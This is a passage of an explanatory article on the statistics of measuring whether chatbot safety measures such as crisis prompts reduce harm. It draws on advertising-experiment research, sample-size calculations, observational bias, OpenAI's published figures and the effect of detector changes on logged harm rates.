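An easy check is to count the people who triggered in each group. If the company held out 30% of users, about 30% of those who triggered should be in the holdout. In the sports retailer's test, the test group was meant to contain 70% of the predicted users and contained 70.06%. A larger gap would suggest a fault, such as an engineer turning the detector off in the holdout to save computing time.

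The company could also use a placebo, such as a neutral notice shown when the crisis prompt would otherwise appear. But a neutral notice also interrupts the conversation, so the comparison would measure only what the helpline message adds to an interruption. It would miss any help or annoyance caused by the interruption itself.

A safer model is harder to test because it answers every message, so no particular event triggers it. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* defines a trigger as a case in which the old and new systems produce different outputs. Finding every such case takes a lot of computation because both systems must run each time, but in the paper's simulations, sampling at most 0.1% of observations was enough to bring the bias close to zero. Two chatbots almost never give identical replies, so a safety team would need a stricter definition, perhaps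 that one reply mentions a helpline and the other does not.

For an opt-in measure, a company usually cannot log which held-out users would have adopted it. If the company never offers a parental control to held-out families, it cannot see which of them would have switched it on. To estimate the effect on families who use the control, it has to divide the difference in average harm between the two groups by the share of families offered the control who switched it on.

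### How many users a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a safer model reduces the share of users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI put this share at about 0.15% a week. How many users would the company need to detect a fall of a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%?

Let p be the rate in the holdout, δ the fall to detect, and n the number of users in each group. Even if the model had no effect, the two rates would differ a little by chance. The typical size of that difference is its standard error:

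```
standard error = √( 2 p (1 − p) / n )
```

Analysts usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass that threshold only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. To pass it 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger. This probability of detecting a real effect is the test's power. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

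```
n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p (1 − p) / δ²

  = 15.68 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.0003²
  ≈ 260,000 users in each group
```

Deaths by suicide are much rarer, at about 14 per 100,000 people each year in the United States. Detecting a 20% drop in that rate would require following 2.8 million people in each group for a year.

| Rate in the holdout | Fall to detect | Users in each group | Expected harms in the holdout |
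|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 20% | 260,000 | 390 |
| 0.15% | 10% | 1.0 million | 1,570 |
| 14 per 100,000 | 20% | 2.8 million | 390 |
| 14 per 100,000 | 10% | 11 million | 1,570 |

(The formula uses the holdout's rate for both groups, which is slightly cautious. Using each group's own rate brings the 20% rows down to about 235,000 and 2.5 million.)

For rare harms, the number of harms needed in the holdout (last column) depends almost entirely on the size of the fall to be detected. Detecting a fall of a fifth takes about 390 harms, whether they come from 260,000 people or 2.8 million. Detecting a fall half that size takes four times as many. The Salk polio trial could detect its vaccine's effect with 115 cases in the placebo group because the vaccine prevented 71% of cases, but few safety measures are likely to work that well.

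Splitting users into equal groups minimises the total number needed for the test, but a smaller holdout share leaves fewer people without the safer model. With a 10% holdout, detecting a 20% fall from 0.15% takes about 1.45 million users, of whom 145,000 go without the safer model, compared with 260,000 when the groups are equal. Reducing the holdout share further in a larger test helps only a little more, because the holdout must include at least about 130,000 users. For a company with many millions of users, the larger test is worthwhile, especially if withholding the measure is ethically contested.

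### When the measure reaches few people

All these figures assume that everyone in the test group gets the measure, but often most people don't. When Wayfair, an online furniture shop, tested a summary of customer reviews, only about 34% of the customers assigned to get it saw it.

Suppose a measure reaches a tenth of users, cuts harm among them by a fifth, and does nothing for the rest. If everyone has the same initial harm rate of 0.15%, the rate in the whole test group falls by a fiftieth, from 0.150% to 0.147%. This effect is a tenth as large as the effect among the users reached. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, comparing the whole groups requires 100 times as many users as comparing only those the measure would reach, or 26 million in each group.

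With a would-have-triggered log, the company needs 260,000 users who triggered in each group. Only one user in ten triggers, so it must assign 2.6 million to each. That is ten times the original number, compared with 100 times without the log. Johnson and colleagues got a gain of about this size from predicted ghost ads in the sports retailer's test. The whole-group estimates had between 5.9 and 16.4 times the variance of the estimates using predicted ghost ads, and required sample size rises in proportion to variance.

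The factor of 100 holds only if people the measure never reaches come to harm as often as those it does reach. That would be odd for a crisis prompt, since the detector is supposed to find people at risk. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* describes the opposite extreme, outcomes that only triggered users can have. In that case, the rate for the whole group falls by the same percentage as the rate among triggered users, so the log does not reduce the sample size needed.

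Real cases lie in between. When harms are rare, the number of users needed for the whole-group comparison is the number needed with the log divided by the share of all harms that happen to people who trigger. If those people suffer a tenth of the harms, the whole-group comparison needs ten times as many users. If the detector is good enough that they suffer half, it needs only twice as many. The log therefore adds the most precision when the detector is poor at finding the people who will come to harm, though even with a good detector it still shows who the prompt was helping.

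The result from the log applies only to people who triggered. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) discusses formulas for scaling it down to estimate the effect across all users.

### Millions of users and wide intervals

Even very large experiments can give imprecise estimates. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 advertising experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. Most reached millions of customers, and together the campaigns cost $2.8 million. The median confidence interval for return on investment (profit after subtracting the cost of the ads, as a percentage of that cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide. For example, an advertiser with an estimated return of 10% could not rule out a 40% loss or a 60% gain.

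Advertising experiments need large samples because ads are cheap and purchases are erratic. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) works through a typical retail campaign in which the ads cost 14 cents a person. Over two weeks people spend $7 on average, but most spend nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. For a healthy return of 25%, the ads have to raise average spending by 35 cents. An experiment with 200,000 users split evenly would fail to detect any effect 74% of the time. With two million users, it would usually detect one.

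Only ten of the 25 experiments had enough power to reliably detect the effect of a campaign that broke even, and only three could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from a return of zero.

The standard deviation of sales was typically about ten times the average. The ratio is higher for rare harms: 26 for a harm that affects 0.15% of people, and 85 for one that affects 14 in 100,000. But a good safety measure might cut harm by a fifth, while the ads in the retail example had to raise sales by only 5%.

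Even an experiment with many users can give an imprecise estimate if it records few outcomes. One of Gordon and colleagues' experiments included 8.3 million people but recorded only 4,102 purchases. The estimated lift was −2.9%, with an interval from −21% to 23%, which is wide enough to include both a clear success and a clear failure.

### Getting more precision from the same users

A company can improve precision by adjusting for data it collected about people before the test. Lewis and Rao adjusted for past purchases where they could. Someone who spent heavily last month is likely to spend heavily this month, and removing that predictable variation leaves less noise. When earlier behaviour has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, the adjustment reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.7 about halves the number of users needed, while a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only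 1%. Past behaviour usually predicts a rare injury poorly, so the adjustment is unlikely to help safety teams much. The data must also come from before the measure could have affected anyone. Adjusting for messages that people sent after seeing a crisis prompt, for example, could remove part of the prompt's effect from the estimate.

Analysts can also discard outcomes from before the first exposure, which the ad cannot have influenced. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier test with placebo ads in which the analysis covered only exposed users and their counterparts, and only the time after first exposure. Together, these restrictions improved precision as much as a 110% increase in sample size would have, with about a quarter of the improvement coming from the time restriction.

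Running the test for longer produces more harms, but the extra time helps less if the same people keep coming to harm, because their later weeks add little new information. A longer test also withholds the measure from the holdout group for longer.

Pooling experiments is often a better option. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, combined 432 experiments with an average of 4 million users each. The combined results gave overwhelming evidence that the ads increased visits to advertisers' websites and conversions, although many of the experiments would have been too weak to show this on their own. Companies that run similar crisis prompts could also pool their results if they agreed on what to count.

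A more common outcome can give a clear result sooner. In those 432 experiments, visits were more frequent than conversions and also easier to increase, with a median lift of 17% compared with 8%. A safety team could likewise measure clicks on the helpline number and have a clear result within days. That result would be useful, but it wouldn't show that fewer people come to harm.

### When a small test finds nothing

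Suppose a company gives 20,000 users a new content filter and withholds it from another 20,000. There are 30 harms in the holdout and 24 in the test group. The difference is far from statistically significant, and someone writes in a report that the filter had no effect on harm.

The data do not support that. The measured fall is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 53% to a rise of about 37%. A test this size would miss a true 20% reduction about 87% of the time, so the company would probably have found "no effect" whether or not the filter worked.

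Statistically significant results from small tests also tend to exaggerate the effect. With 30 harms in the holdout, the difference is significant only if the test group has about 16 or fewer, a fall of nearly half. A filter that truly prevents a fifth of harms can therefore pass the test only if chance makes it look more than twice as effective as it is. Lewis and Rao point out the same exaggeration in advertising. If a company runs many small tests and announces only the significant results, the published effects will be much too large.

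The company can conclude that a measure does not work well enough to keep only if the interval excludes every benefit that would justify keeping it. Suppose the smallest such benefit for the filter is a 10% fall in harm. An interval from a 3% fall to a 4% rise would then be a good reason to drop the filter, while an interval from a 53% fall to a 37% rise would be a reason to run a bigger test. The company should choose the 10% threshold before the test starts and use it to set the sample size. At a harm rate of 0.15%, it would need about a million users in each group rather than 20,000.

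## How far observational estimates of advertising miss the experimental answer

Because a holdout can require millions of users, many advertisers skip it and adjust statistically for differences between people who saw the ads and people who did not. Researchers have checked such estimates against the results of campaigns that had a holdout. Even at Facebook, which keeps unusually detailed logs, the adjusted estimates were typically several times too high.

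### How likely buyers come to see more ads

On Facebook, an advertiser first chooses an objective, such as sales, and an audience, which it can narrow by age, location, interests or past behaviour (retargeting). In a comparison of exposed and unexposed users within that audience, the bias comes from whatever determines who sees the ad. The advertiser's choices alone do not bias the comparison, because both groups belong to the same audience.

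Each time one of these users opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an auction for the available ad slots. As Gordon and colleagues explain, the platform considers each bid, the quality of the ad, and the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants. If a shoe company bids the same amount for two people, the one more likely to buy shoes is more likely to see the ad. Facebook keeps updating these predictions during the campaign.

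Other advertisers' bids also affect who sees the ad. If a toy company bids heavily for mothers, mothers in the shoe company's audience will see fewer shoe ads. If mothers also buy more shoes than other people, the unexposed group will contain more likely buyers, and the shoe ads will look less effective than they are. An algorithm that optimises for clicks can have a similar effect, because people who often click on ads may buy less. In one of the 15 Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues studied, people who saw the ads bought about 40% less often than people who did not, although the experiment found no clear effect in either direction. Usually, though, the bias makes ads look more effective than they are.

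### Activity bias

People who spend more time online see more ads and also do more of everything else there, including shopping. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2011) called the resulting error "activity bias" in *Here, there, and everywhere*.

Suppose an ad that has no effect goes out to 100,000 people. During the week of the campaign, half of them are often online and half are rarely online.

| The person's week | Saw the ad | Purchases | Did not see it | Purchases |
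|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often online | 40,000 | 800 (2%) | 10,000 | 200 (2%) |
| Rarely online | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 40,000 | 200 (0.5%) |
| Everyone | 50,000 | 850 (1.7%) | 50,000 | 400 (0.8%) |

In each of the first two rows, people who saw the ad bought exactly as often as people who did not. Overall, the exposed group bought more than twice as often, so the simple comparison shows a 113% lift for an ad that had no effect.

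Data on people's past habits only partly solves this. Someone on holiday this week may have spent all of last month online, and their log for that month would look the same as the log of someone still at a desk.

Lewis and colleagues were the first to compare experimental estimates of online advertising's effects with estimates from observational methods, which do not use random assignment. The campaign they studied reached 95% of Yahoo!'s American traffic. This left hardly any unexposed Americans for comparison, so they had to use a matched sample of people in other countries.

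Selection doesn't have to be strong to produce a large error. Consider again the retail campaign in which successful ads raise average spending by 35 cents and the standard deviation is $75. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, calculate what share of the variation in spending the ads explain when the exposed and unexposed groups are the same size:

```
share explained = ¼ × (difference in averages / standard deviation)²
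                = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)²
                = 0.0000054
```

Suppose the two groups also differ in a way that the log does not record, and that this difference explains 0.0001 of the variation. By the same formula, it creates a gap of $1.50. The analyst would see exposed people spending $1.85 more and overstate the effect of the ads about fivefold. To trust the estimate, the analyst would have to be confident that the recorded data omits no difference of even that size, which Lewis and colleagues consider unreasonable.

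### Switching off eBay's search ads

Search advertising has a particularly obvious selection problem. Someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine is probably going to eBay already. If an eBay ad appears above the ordinary results, that person may click it and buy shoes, and a log-based method will credit the ad with the sale.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments on search advertising at eBay. Some of these switched off search ads in a random selection of the 210 US media markets, and the researchers compared how sales changed in places with and without the ads. The returns on search advertising were a fraction of non-experimental estimates, and ads on searches that included eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit.

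The experiments show how misleading it can be to count purchases that follow a click. They provide less evidence about careful statistical adjustment, because randomising whole markets gives no experimental benchmark for methods that compare individual users.

After the press reported eBay's findings, most other companies kept advertising as before. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, examined five years of bidding data that included this period. Among firms in eBay's position, with no competitors advertising on searches for their name, an estimated 11% stopped buying those ads. The rest may have had reason to expect a different result for a less famous brand, but firms did not start experimenting more to find out.

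### How the adjustments work

More careful analysts try to compare each exposed user with similar unexposed users. This can work only if some similar users missed the ad by accident, as happens in online advertising. An advertiser may spend its daily budget before a user logs on, or a user may get distracted and never scroll down to the ad.

Propensity matching uses these accidents. The analyst first estimates each user's propensity score, the probability of seeing the ad given everything recorded about them in the log. In the invented campaign, the score is 80% for people who were often online and 20% for everyone else. The analyst then compares exposed and unexposed people with similar scores. Exposed and unexposed people have the same purchase rate within each group, 2% in one and 0.5% in the other, so the analyst correctly estimates that the ad had no effect.

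The score condenses thousands of characteristics into one number, so it is easy to find two people with the same score even though it is impossible to find two who are alike in 5,000 ways. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that matching on the score removes the bias if matching on all the characteristics would have removed it.

Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts how likely each user would have been to buy without the ad. The analyst subtracts these predictions from what exposed users did, then uses the unexposed users to correct the model's mistakes:

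```
effect on the exposed =
    average of (actual − predicted purchases) among exposed users
  − average of (actual − predicted purchases) among unexposed users,
    reweighted to resemble the exposed users
```

Suppose the second model predicts a purchase rate of 1% for people who were often online, when the true rate is 2%. It predicts 450 purchases among exposed users, who made 850, so the ad seems to have caused 400. But among the 10,000 unexposed people who were often online, the model predicts 100 purchases and there were 200. Because there are four times as many exposed people of this type, the analyst multiplies the error of 100 by four and subtracts the resulting 400 from the estimate. The estimated effect is back to zero, even though one of the two models was badly wrong.

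The method also prevents the models from memorising the purchases they predict. Gordon and colleagues divided each campaign's users into three parts, trained the models on two and made predictions for the third. They repeated this until every part had predictions.

Now suppose the log does not show who was often online. Everybody in the example then has a propensity score of 50%, and the second model predicts a purchase rate of 0.8% for everybody. Propensity matching and double machine learning both estimate that the ad raised the purchase rate by 0.9 percentage points, the same error as in the simple comparison. A better algorithm could not fix this, because the log lacks the information it would need.

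### Fifteen experiments, six methods

In their comparison of 15 Facebook experiments from 2015, Gordon and colleagues tried six methods, including propensity matching and several that also modelled purchases. They had data on users' age, gender, friends and phones, census data about their neighbourhoods, and the number of ads each user had seen in the week before the campaign. They also had Facebook's "match score", which summarised thousands of behaviours to measure how closely a user resembled those who saw the ads.

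The table shows six of the campaigns. The adjusted estimates use all the available data and come from a form of propensity matching that groups users by score.

| Campaign | Lift in the experiment | No adjustment | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 25.5 million users | 73% | 216% | 99% |
| Online shop, 13.3 million | 8.6% | 292% | 7% |
| Retailer, 2.4 million | 30% | 117% | 94% |
| Online shop, 71 million | 2.4% | 3,974% | 1,724% |
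| Retailer, 9.8 million | 2.4% | 26% | −13% |
| Online shop, 18.5 million | 450% | 578% | 306% |

(The first campaign is the retailer's two-week campaign, for which the 2016 version of the study gave 77% and 416%. The 2018 version prints its unadjusted figures as ratios, such as 316%, so the table subtracts 100 to turn them into lifts.)

Adjustment removed most of the bias in the first campaign and almost all of it in the second. The third campaign's adjusted estimate was still three times too high, and the fourth's was implausible. Only 6.6% of eligible users in the fourth campaign saw the ads, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that this allowed Facebook's system to be highly selective in choosing the people most likely to buy. In the last two campaigns, adjustment overcorrected, giving estimates below the experimental results.

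In half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, every method's estimate was off by more than a factor of three. No method was consistently best. Matching on age and gender alone, which Gordon and colleagues describe as common in the industry, did not improve the estimate for the first retailer, which was 222%. Adding census data helped little, but adding the match score often helped more.

An analyst without the experimental results would have had trouble telling the good estimates from the bad ones. The usual check on a matching method is whether the matched groups look alike. They did in all 15 experiments, including the one with the estimate of 1,724%, but this check can't detect differences in characteristics that weren't logged.

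### 663 experiments

Fifteen hand-picked campaigns, none of which used retargeting, cannot show how observational methods perform in general, so Gordon and colleagues took a random sample of large American experiments for *Close Enough?*. The experiments began between November 2019 and March 2020, and the median one lasted 30 days and included about 7.4 million users. Most measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons.

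They also had far more data about each user, with more than 5,000 features that included thousands of declared interests, measures of recent activity on Facebook, and up to a month of earlier purchases or visits to the advertiser's site. The data included Facebook's own prediction, made when the ad first entered an auction for that user, of how likely the user was to do what the advertiser wanted. Few advertisers or measurement companies could obtain comparable data.

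Advertisers classify outcomes by how close they are to a sale, in what they call a purchase funnel. Viewing a page comes early, adding something to a basket comes in the middle, and buying or registering comes late. The median lifts were as follows:

| Stage of the funnel | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 18% | 58% | 176% |
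| Late | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than propensity matching, but its median estimate for late outcomes was still nearly five times too high. Where the ads had a statistically significant effect, its estimates differed significantly from the experimental ones in 75% of cases, compared with 91% for propensity matching.

The medians understate how unreliable individual estimates were, because some estimates were too high and others too low. For a typical late outcome, double machine learning missed the experimental lift by 57 percentage points. An advertiser whose campaign had a true lift of 5% could easily have concluded that it was very successful or that it had driven customers away.

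In roughly four-fifths of cases, each adjustment method came closer to the experimental result than the simple comparison did. But double machine learning removed at least 80% of the error in only about 20% of cases for early outcomes, 42% for middle outcomes and 31% for late ones.

Even if log-based estimates are wrong, an advertiser might be able to use them to identify an exceptionally effective campaign, but could not reliably tell a weak campaign from one that had no effect. Gordon and colleagues sorted the outcomes at each stage into ten groups by experimental lift. For late outcomes, the median experimental lift rose from −1.4% in the lowest group to 14.5% in the seventh. The corresponding medians from double machine learning were 12%, 29%, 8%, 20%, −7%, 9% and 17%, which shows no useful order. The estimates clearly rose with experimental lift only in the top three groups, where the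 experimental medians were 29%, 60% and 147%. The method ranked early outcomes fairly well on average.

### A problem of data more than of models

Gordon and colleagues believe the main problem is missing data, and that better models would not help much. To work out why a user saw an ad, an analyst would need to know whether the ad entered a particular auction, whether it won, and whether the user scrolled far enough to see it. All of this can change from one auction to the next.

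Facebook's logs contained little of this detail. The researchers had most of the user data as it stood on the Sunday before the campaign, and the predicted response from the first auction. An analyst with this data would match someone whose phone broke in the third week of a campaign advertising phones with someone whose phone still worked.

Keeping the missing data would be expensive. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and different engineering teams manage different parts of the system. Gordon and colleagues doubt that a company could justify the cost when it can run experiments instead.

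They could not test this diagnosis directly because they also lacked the auction data. The 15-experiment study provides some support for it. The researchers simulated a hidden characteristic and calculated how strongly it would have to predict both exposure and purchases to explain the remaining error. For the retailer with 25.5 million users, a characteristic about as informative as the census data would have been enough. For the online shop with the estimate of 1,724%, the characteristic would have needed between five and ten times the explanatory power of all the data they had. The diagnosis also fits a study by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system, kept records of individual bids, and used those records to match an experimental result.

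All three researchers on the larger study worked for Facebook's parent company at the time, two of them for three hours a week to get access to the data. The results are unfavourable to Facebook's logs, but Facebook also provides experiments, so the conclusion that advertisers still need them is in its interest.

### Where the estimates came closer

Gordon and colleagues also looked for kinds of campaign in which the two methods worked better. The most important factor was whether a campaign was prospecting (aimed at new customers) or retargeting, with smaller errors for prospecting. Retargeted people differ more in how close they are to buying, and the log may not show how much they differ.

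The methods also did better when few people in the holdout bought anything. If almost nobody buys without seeing the ad, the ad must have caused nearly all the purchases in the exposed group, and there is little selection bias to remove. Errors also tended to be smaller in large campaigns that left many users unexposed, probably because the analyst had more potential matches to choose from.

These are patterns across campaigns, so the estimate for any one campaign could still be poor. Even in the favourable settings, the average error remained large.

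### Is a safety trigger easier to study than an ad auction?

A company that deploys a safety measure may understand exposure better than Facebook's researchers did. Suppose a chatbot shows a crisis prompt whenever a detector gives a message a risk score of 0.80 or more. Unlike an ad, the prompt doesn't depend on an auction or a daily budget. The company can log the score, the threshold and the detector version as each message is scored. It would then have a record of what determined exposure, which Facebook's logs lacked.

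Every message with a score of 0.85 triggers the prompt and no message with a score of 0.75 does. The company therefore knows exactly why each user got the prompt, but it has no equally risky users who missed it to use as a comparison. Gordon and colleagues point out that matching would fail in the same way if an analyst knew everything about a fully predictable ad system, because every propensity score would be 0 or 1.

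Gordon and colleagues suggest comparing people just on either side of the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, a user who scores 0.79 is probably very similar to one who scores 0.81, but only one sees the prompt. This comparison could give a credible estimate for borderline cases, but it wouldn't show what the prompt does for a user who scores 0.99. Gordon and colleagues doubted that the approach would be popular in advertising, since a platform capable of it could probably run an experiment. A safety team may have more use for it, because it may have ethical reasons for not running an experiment.

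Detector failures could also provide a comparison group. If the detector sometimes fails to respond in time, some high-scoring users will miss the prompt. Comparing them with users who had the same score and saw the prompt would be reasonable if the failures were unrelated to risk. But failures might be more common in very long conversations, for example, and people in those conversations might be at higher risk.

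The advantage of a known rule disappears if people choose whether to use the measure. A parent may switch on a parental control because of a worrying conversation at dinner, which the chatbot company cannot log.

Small hidden differences between exposed and unexposed users can also bias estimates for rare harms about as easily as estimates for retail sales. Suppose a harm affects 0.15% of users and a measure lowers that rate by a fifth, or 0.03 percentage points. If the two groups are the same size, the measure explains only 0.000015 of the variation in harm. An unrecorded difference that explained 0.0001 of the variation would create a gap of about 0.077 points between the groups' harm rates. If the exposed users were the riskier group, the measure would appear to raise harm by 0.047 points.

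The advertising estimates were better when few people would have bought without the ad, but the rarity of serious harm doesn't give estimates for safety measures the same advantage. An ad adds purchases, so if almost nobody in the exposed group would have bought without it, it must have caused most of their purchases. A safety measure prevents harm, so it had almost nothing to prevent if almost nobody exposed to it would otherwise have come to harm.

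Having many unexposed users does little to make an observational estimate reliable. A crisis prompt shown to 0.15% of users leaves 99.85% for comparison, but if the detector works, very few of them will be at the same level of risk as those who saw it.

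## What a fall in the logged harm rate can and cannot show

When unexposed users make a poor comparison group, a company can compare figures from before and after it introduced a safety measure. OpenAI did this in its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations in ChatGPT, and added ratings by clinicians and scores on test conversations. Together these results are good evidence that the chatbot's replies improved, but much weaker evidence that fewer people came to harm.

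### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI gave all three kinds of evidence for each of three subjects.

| Subject | Real conversations: fall in replies short of OpenAI's standards | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies | Test conversations: share of replies meeting the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

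The figures from real conversations, which OpenAI calls production traffic, use the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August as the baseline. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The test scores come from automated graders and compare the new model with the previous GPT-5.

The tests hold the conversations constant, but OpenAI deliberately chose hard ones and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The production figures do, but they combine the effects of several safeguards introduced close together.

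*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that OpenAI would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model and would introduce parental controls within a month. Break reminders were already running. By 28 September, OpenAI had started testing the rerouting, according to the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI updated the model on 3 October and had also expanded access to crisis hotlines by the end of October. Break reminders probably had little effect on the wording of replies, but rerouting changes which model writes them, so some of the fall in bad replies could be due to rerouting rather than the new model.

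According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If engineers build a test from the conversations on which the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%, even though neither model is better.

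This may have exaggerated the largest gains in the table, which were on two new sets of conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. Scores rose much less on two self-harm sets that already existed when the August model came out, from 87% to 93% and from about 80% to 89%. The difference could also be real, since OpenAI was only then adding mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and may have had more to fix in those areas.

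Still, all nine comparisons show an improvement, and they have different weaknesses. The choice of test conversations cannot explain the fall in the harm rate logged in real traffic, and clinicians' preference for one model's replies over another's cannot be a result of rerouting. By OpenAI's own standards, the replies got better, probably by a lot.

OpenAI's next set of figures supports a narrower claim. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update for risk that becomes clear only gradually, including short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Within long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively. All four figures come from internal tests that imitate high-risk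 situations. The underlying rates are also needed to interpret them, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

### From better replies to fewer people harmed

Suppose 1,000 people in crisis talk to a chatbot. Before an update, 10% of them get a bad reply, and afterwards 3.5% do, a fall of 65%. Suppose also that someone who gets a good reply has a 1% chance of coming to harm that week, and that a bad reply raises that chance to 2%.

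```
before:  900 × 1% + 100 × 2% = 11.00 people harmed
after:   965 × 1% +  35 × 2% = 10.35 people harmed
```

Harm falls by only 6%, because bad replies caused little of it. If a bad reply raised the risk tenfold, harm would fall by 31%. If a bad reply made no difference to what the person did, harm would not fall at all. OpenAI's report gives an estimate of the 65%, but not of how much a bad reply raises the risk.

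Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. The 0.15% of them who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would be about 1.2 million people a week, so even a small effect from the safeguards could matter a great deal. But this percentage is a poor measure of how well the safeguards work, because it could rise if more people are in crisis or if more people in crisis trust the chatbot enough to tell it.

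Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. People can also get worse without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, for example by losing sleep or withdrawing from friends. Morrin recommends asking people how they feel after a conversation and, with their consent, linking transcripts to health records.

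A reply that looks safe can also be wrong. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The models acknowledged patients' feelings almost perfectly, but in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They tended to calm patients down or offer crisis resources in the middle of the exercise, which defeats its purpose. These results suggest that a grader could reward a crisis referral in a conversation where a therapist would advise against one. They are not evidence that OpenAI's update did harm, because other models graded the simulations and few ChatGPT users are doing such an exercise.

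Tests can also misrepresent how often a chatbot fails in real use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. On published tests, Ash fell short on 0.4% to 11% of suicide and self-harm prompts. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found three mentions of self-harm that did not lead to crisis resources, and no such failures for suicide risk. However, four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, the tests left out a separate safety filter used in the real conversations, and the clinicians reviewed only conversations that an AI judge had flagged. The true gap between failure rates in tests and in real use is therefore probably smaller than it looks. But if the failures found in a test are rare in real use, fixing them will prevent less harm than the test scores suggest.

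When OpenAI published its October figures, an article in the newsletter Platformer expressed hope that the company would release data within six months or a year on whether the harms themselves had become less common, but OpenAI's May 2026 update again reported on replies.

### When the detector changes

Suppose a company publishes its logged harm rate, and the rate falls after a launch. Before concluding that harm has fallen, the company should check whether anyone has changed the detector.

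Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, both before and after the launch. The detector's recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, stays at 60%, but engineers reduce its false positives from 0.2% to 0.1% of harmless conversations.

| Per million conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 600 | 600 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,998 | 999 |
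| All flagged | 2,598 | 1,599 |
| Logged harm rate | 0.26% | 0.16% |

The logged harm rate falls by 38%, although the number of harmful conversations does not change. The fall is so large because most of the flags are false, as in screening for a rare disease.

A company that knows both error rates can correct for them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a standard formula, in which r is recall and f is the false positive rate:

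```
true rate = (logged rate − f) / (r − f)

before:  (0.2598% − 0.2%) / (60% − 0.2%) = 0.1%
after:   (0.1599% − 0.1%) / (60% − 0.1%) = 0.1%
```

The error rates have to be up to date. If the company used the old value of f after the launch, it would get a harm rate of −0.07%, which is obviously wrong. Smaller errors in f are harder to notice. If staff had put f at 0.18% instead of 0.2% before the launch, they would have estimated the harm rate at 0.13%, a third too high. Measuring f to within 0.02 percentage points takes reliable labels for about 200,000 harmless conversations.

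A better approach is to measure harm separately from the system that acts on it. For *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), Facebook had reviewers label a sample of the content people saw, whether or not a detector had flagged it. Facebook estimated that the prevalence of hate speech, meaning the share of views that included it, was 10 or 11 per 10,000. A change to the detector may affect what people see, but not how Facebook counts hate speech.

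Dobi and colleagues do something similar every day at Pinterest, with a language model as the labeller. To avoid labelling many harmless images, they sample more heavily from items that a safety model scores as risky. They then correct for this in the calculation, so an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this method made the sample 6 to 11 times richer in violations without biasing the estimate.

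But labellers can change too. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta wrote that nudity on Instagram had only appeared to increase, because the company had become better at measuring it. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it attributed increases in several categories largely to new training and procedures for reviewers. Meta had a reason to explain these changes because they made its figures look worse. A company might be less likely to investigate if similar changes made its figures look better.

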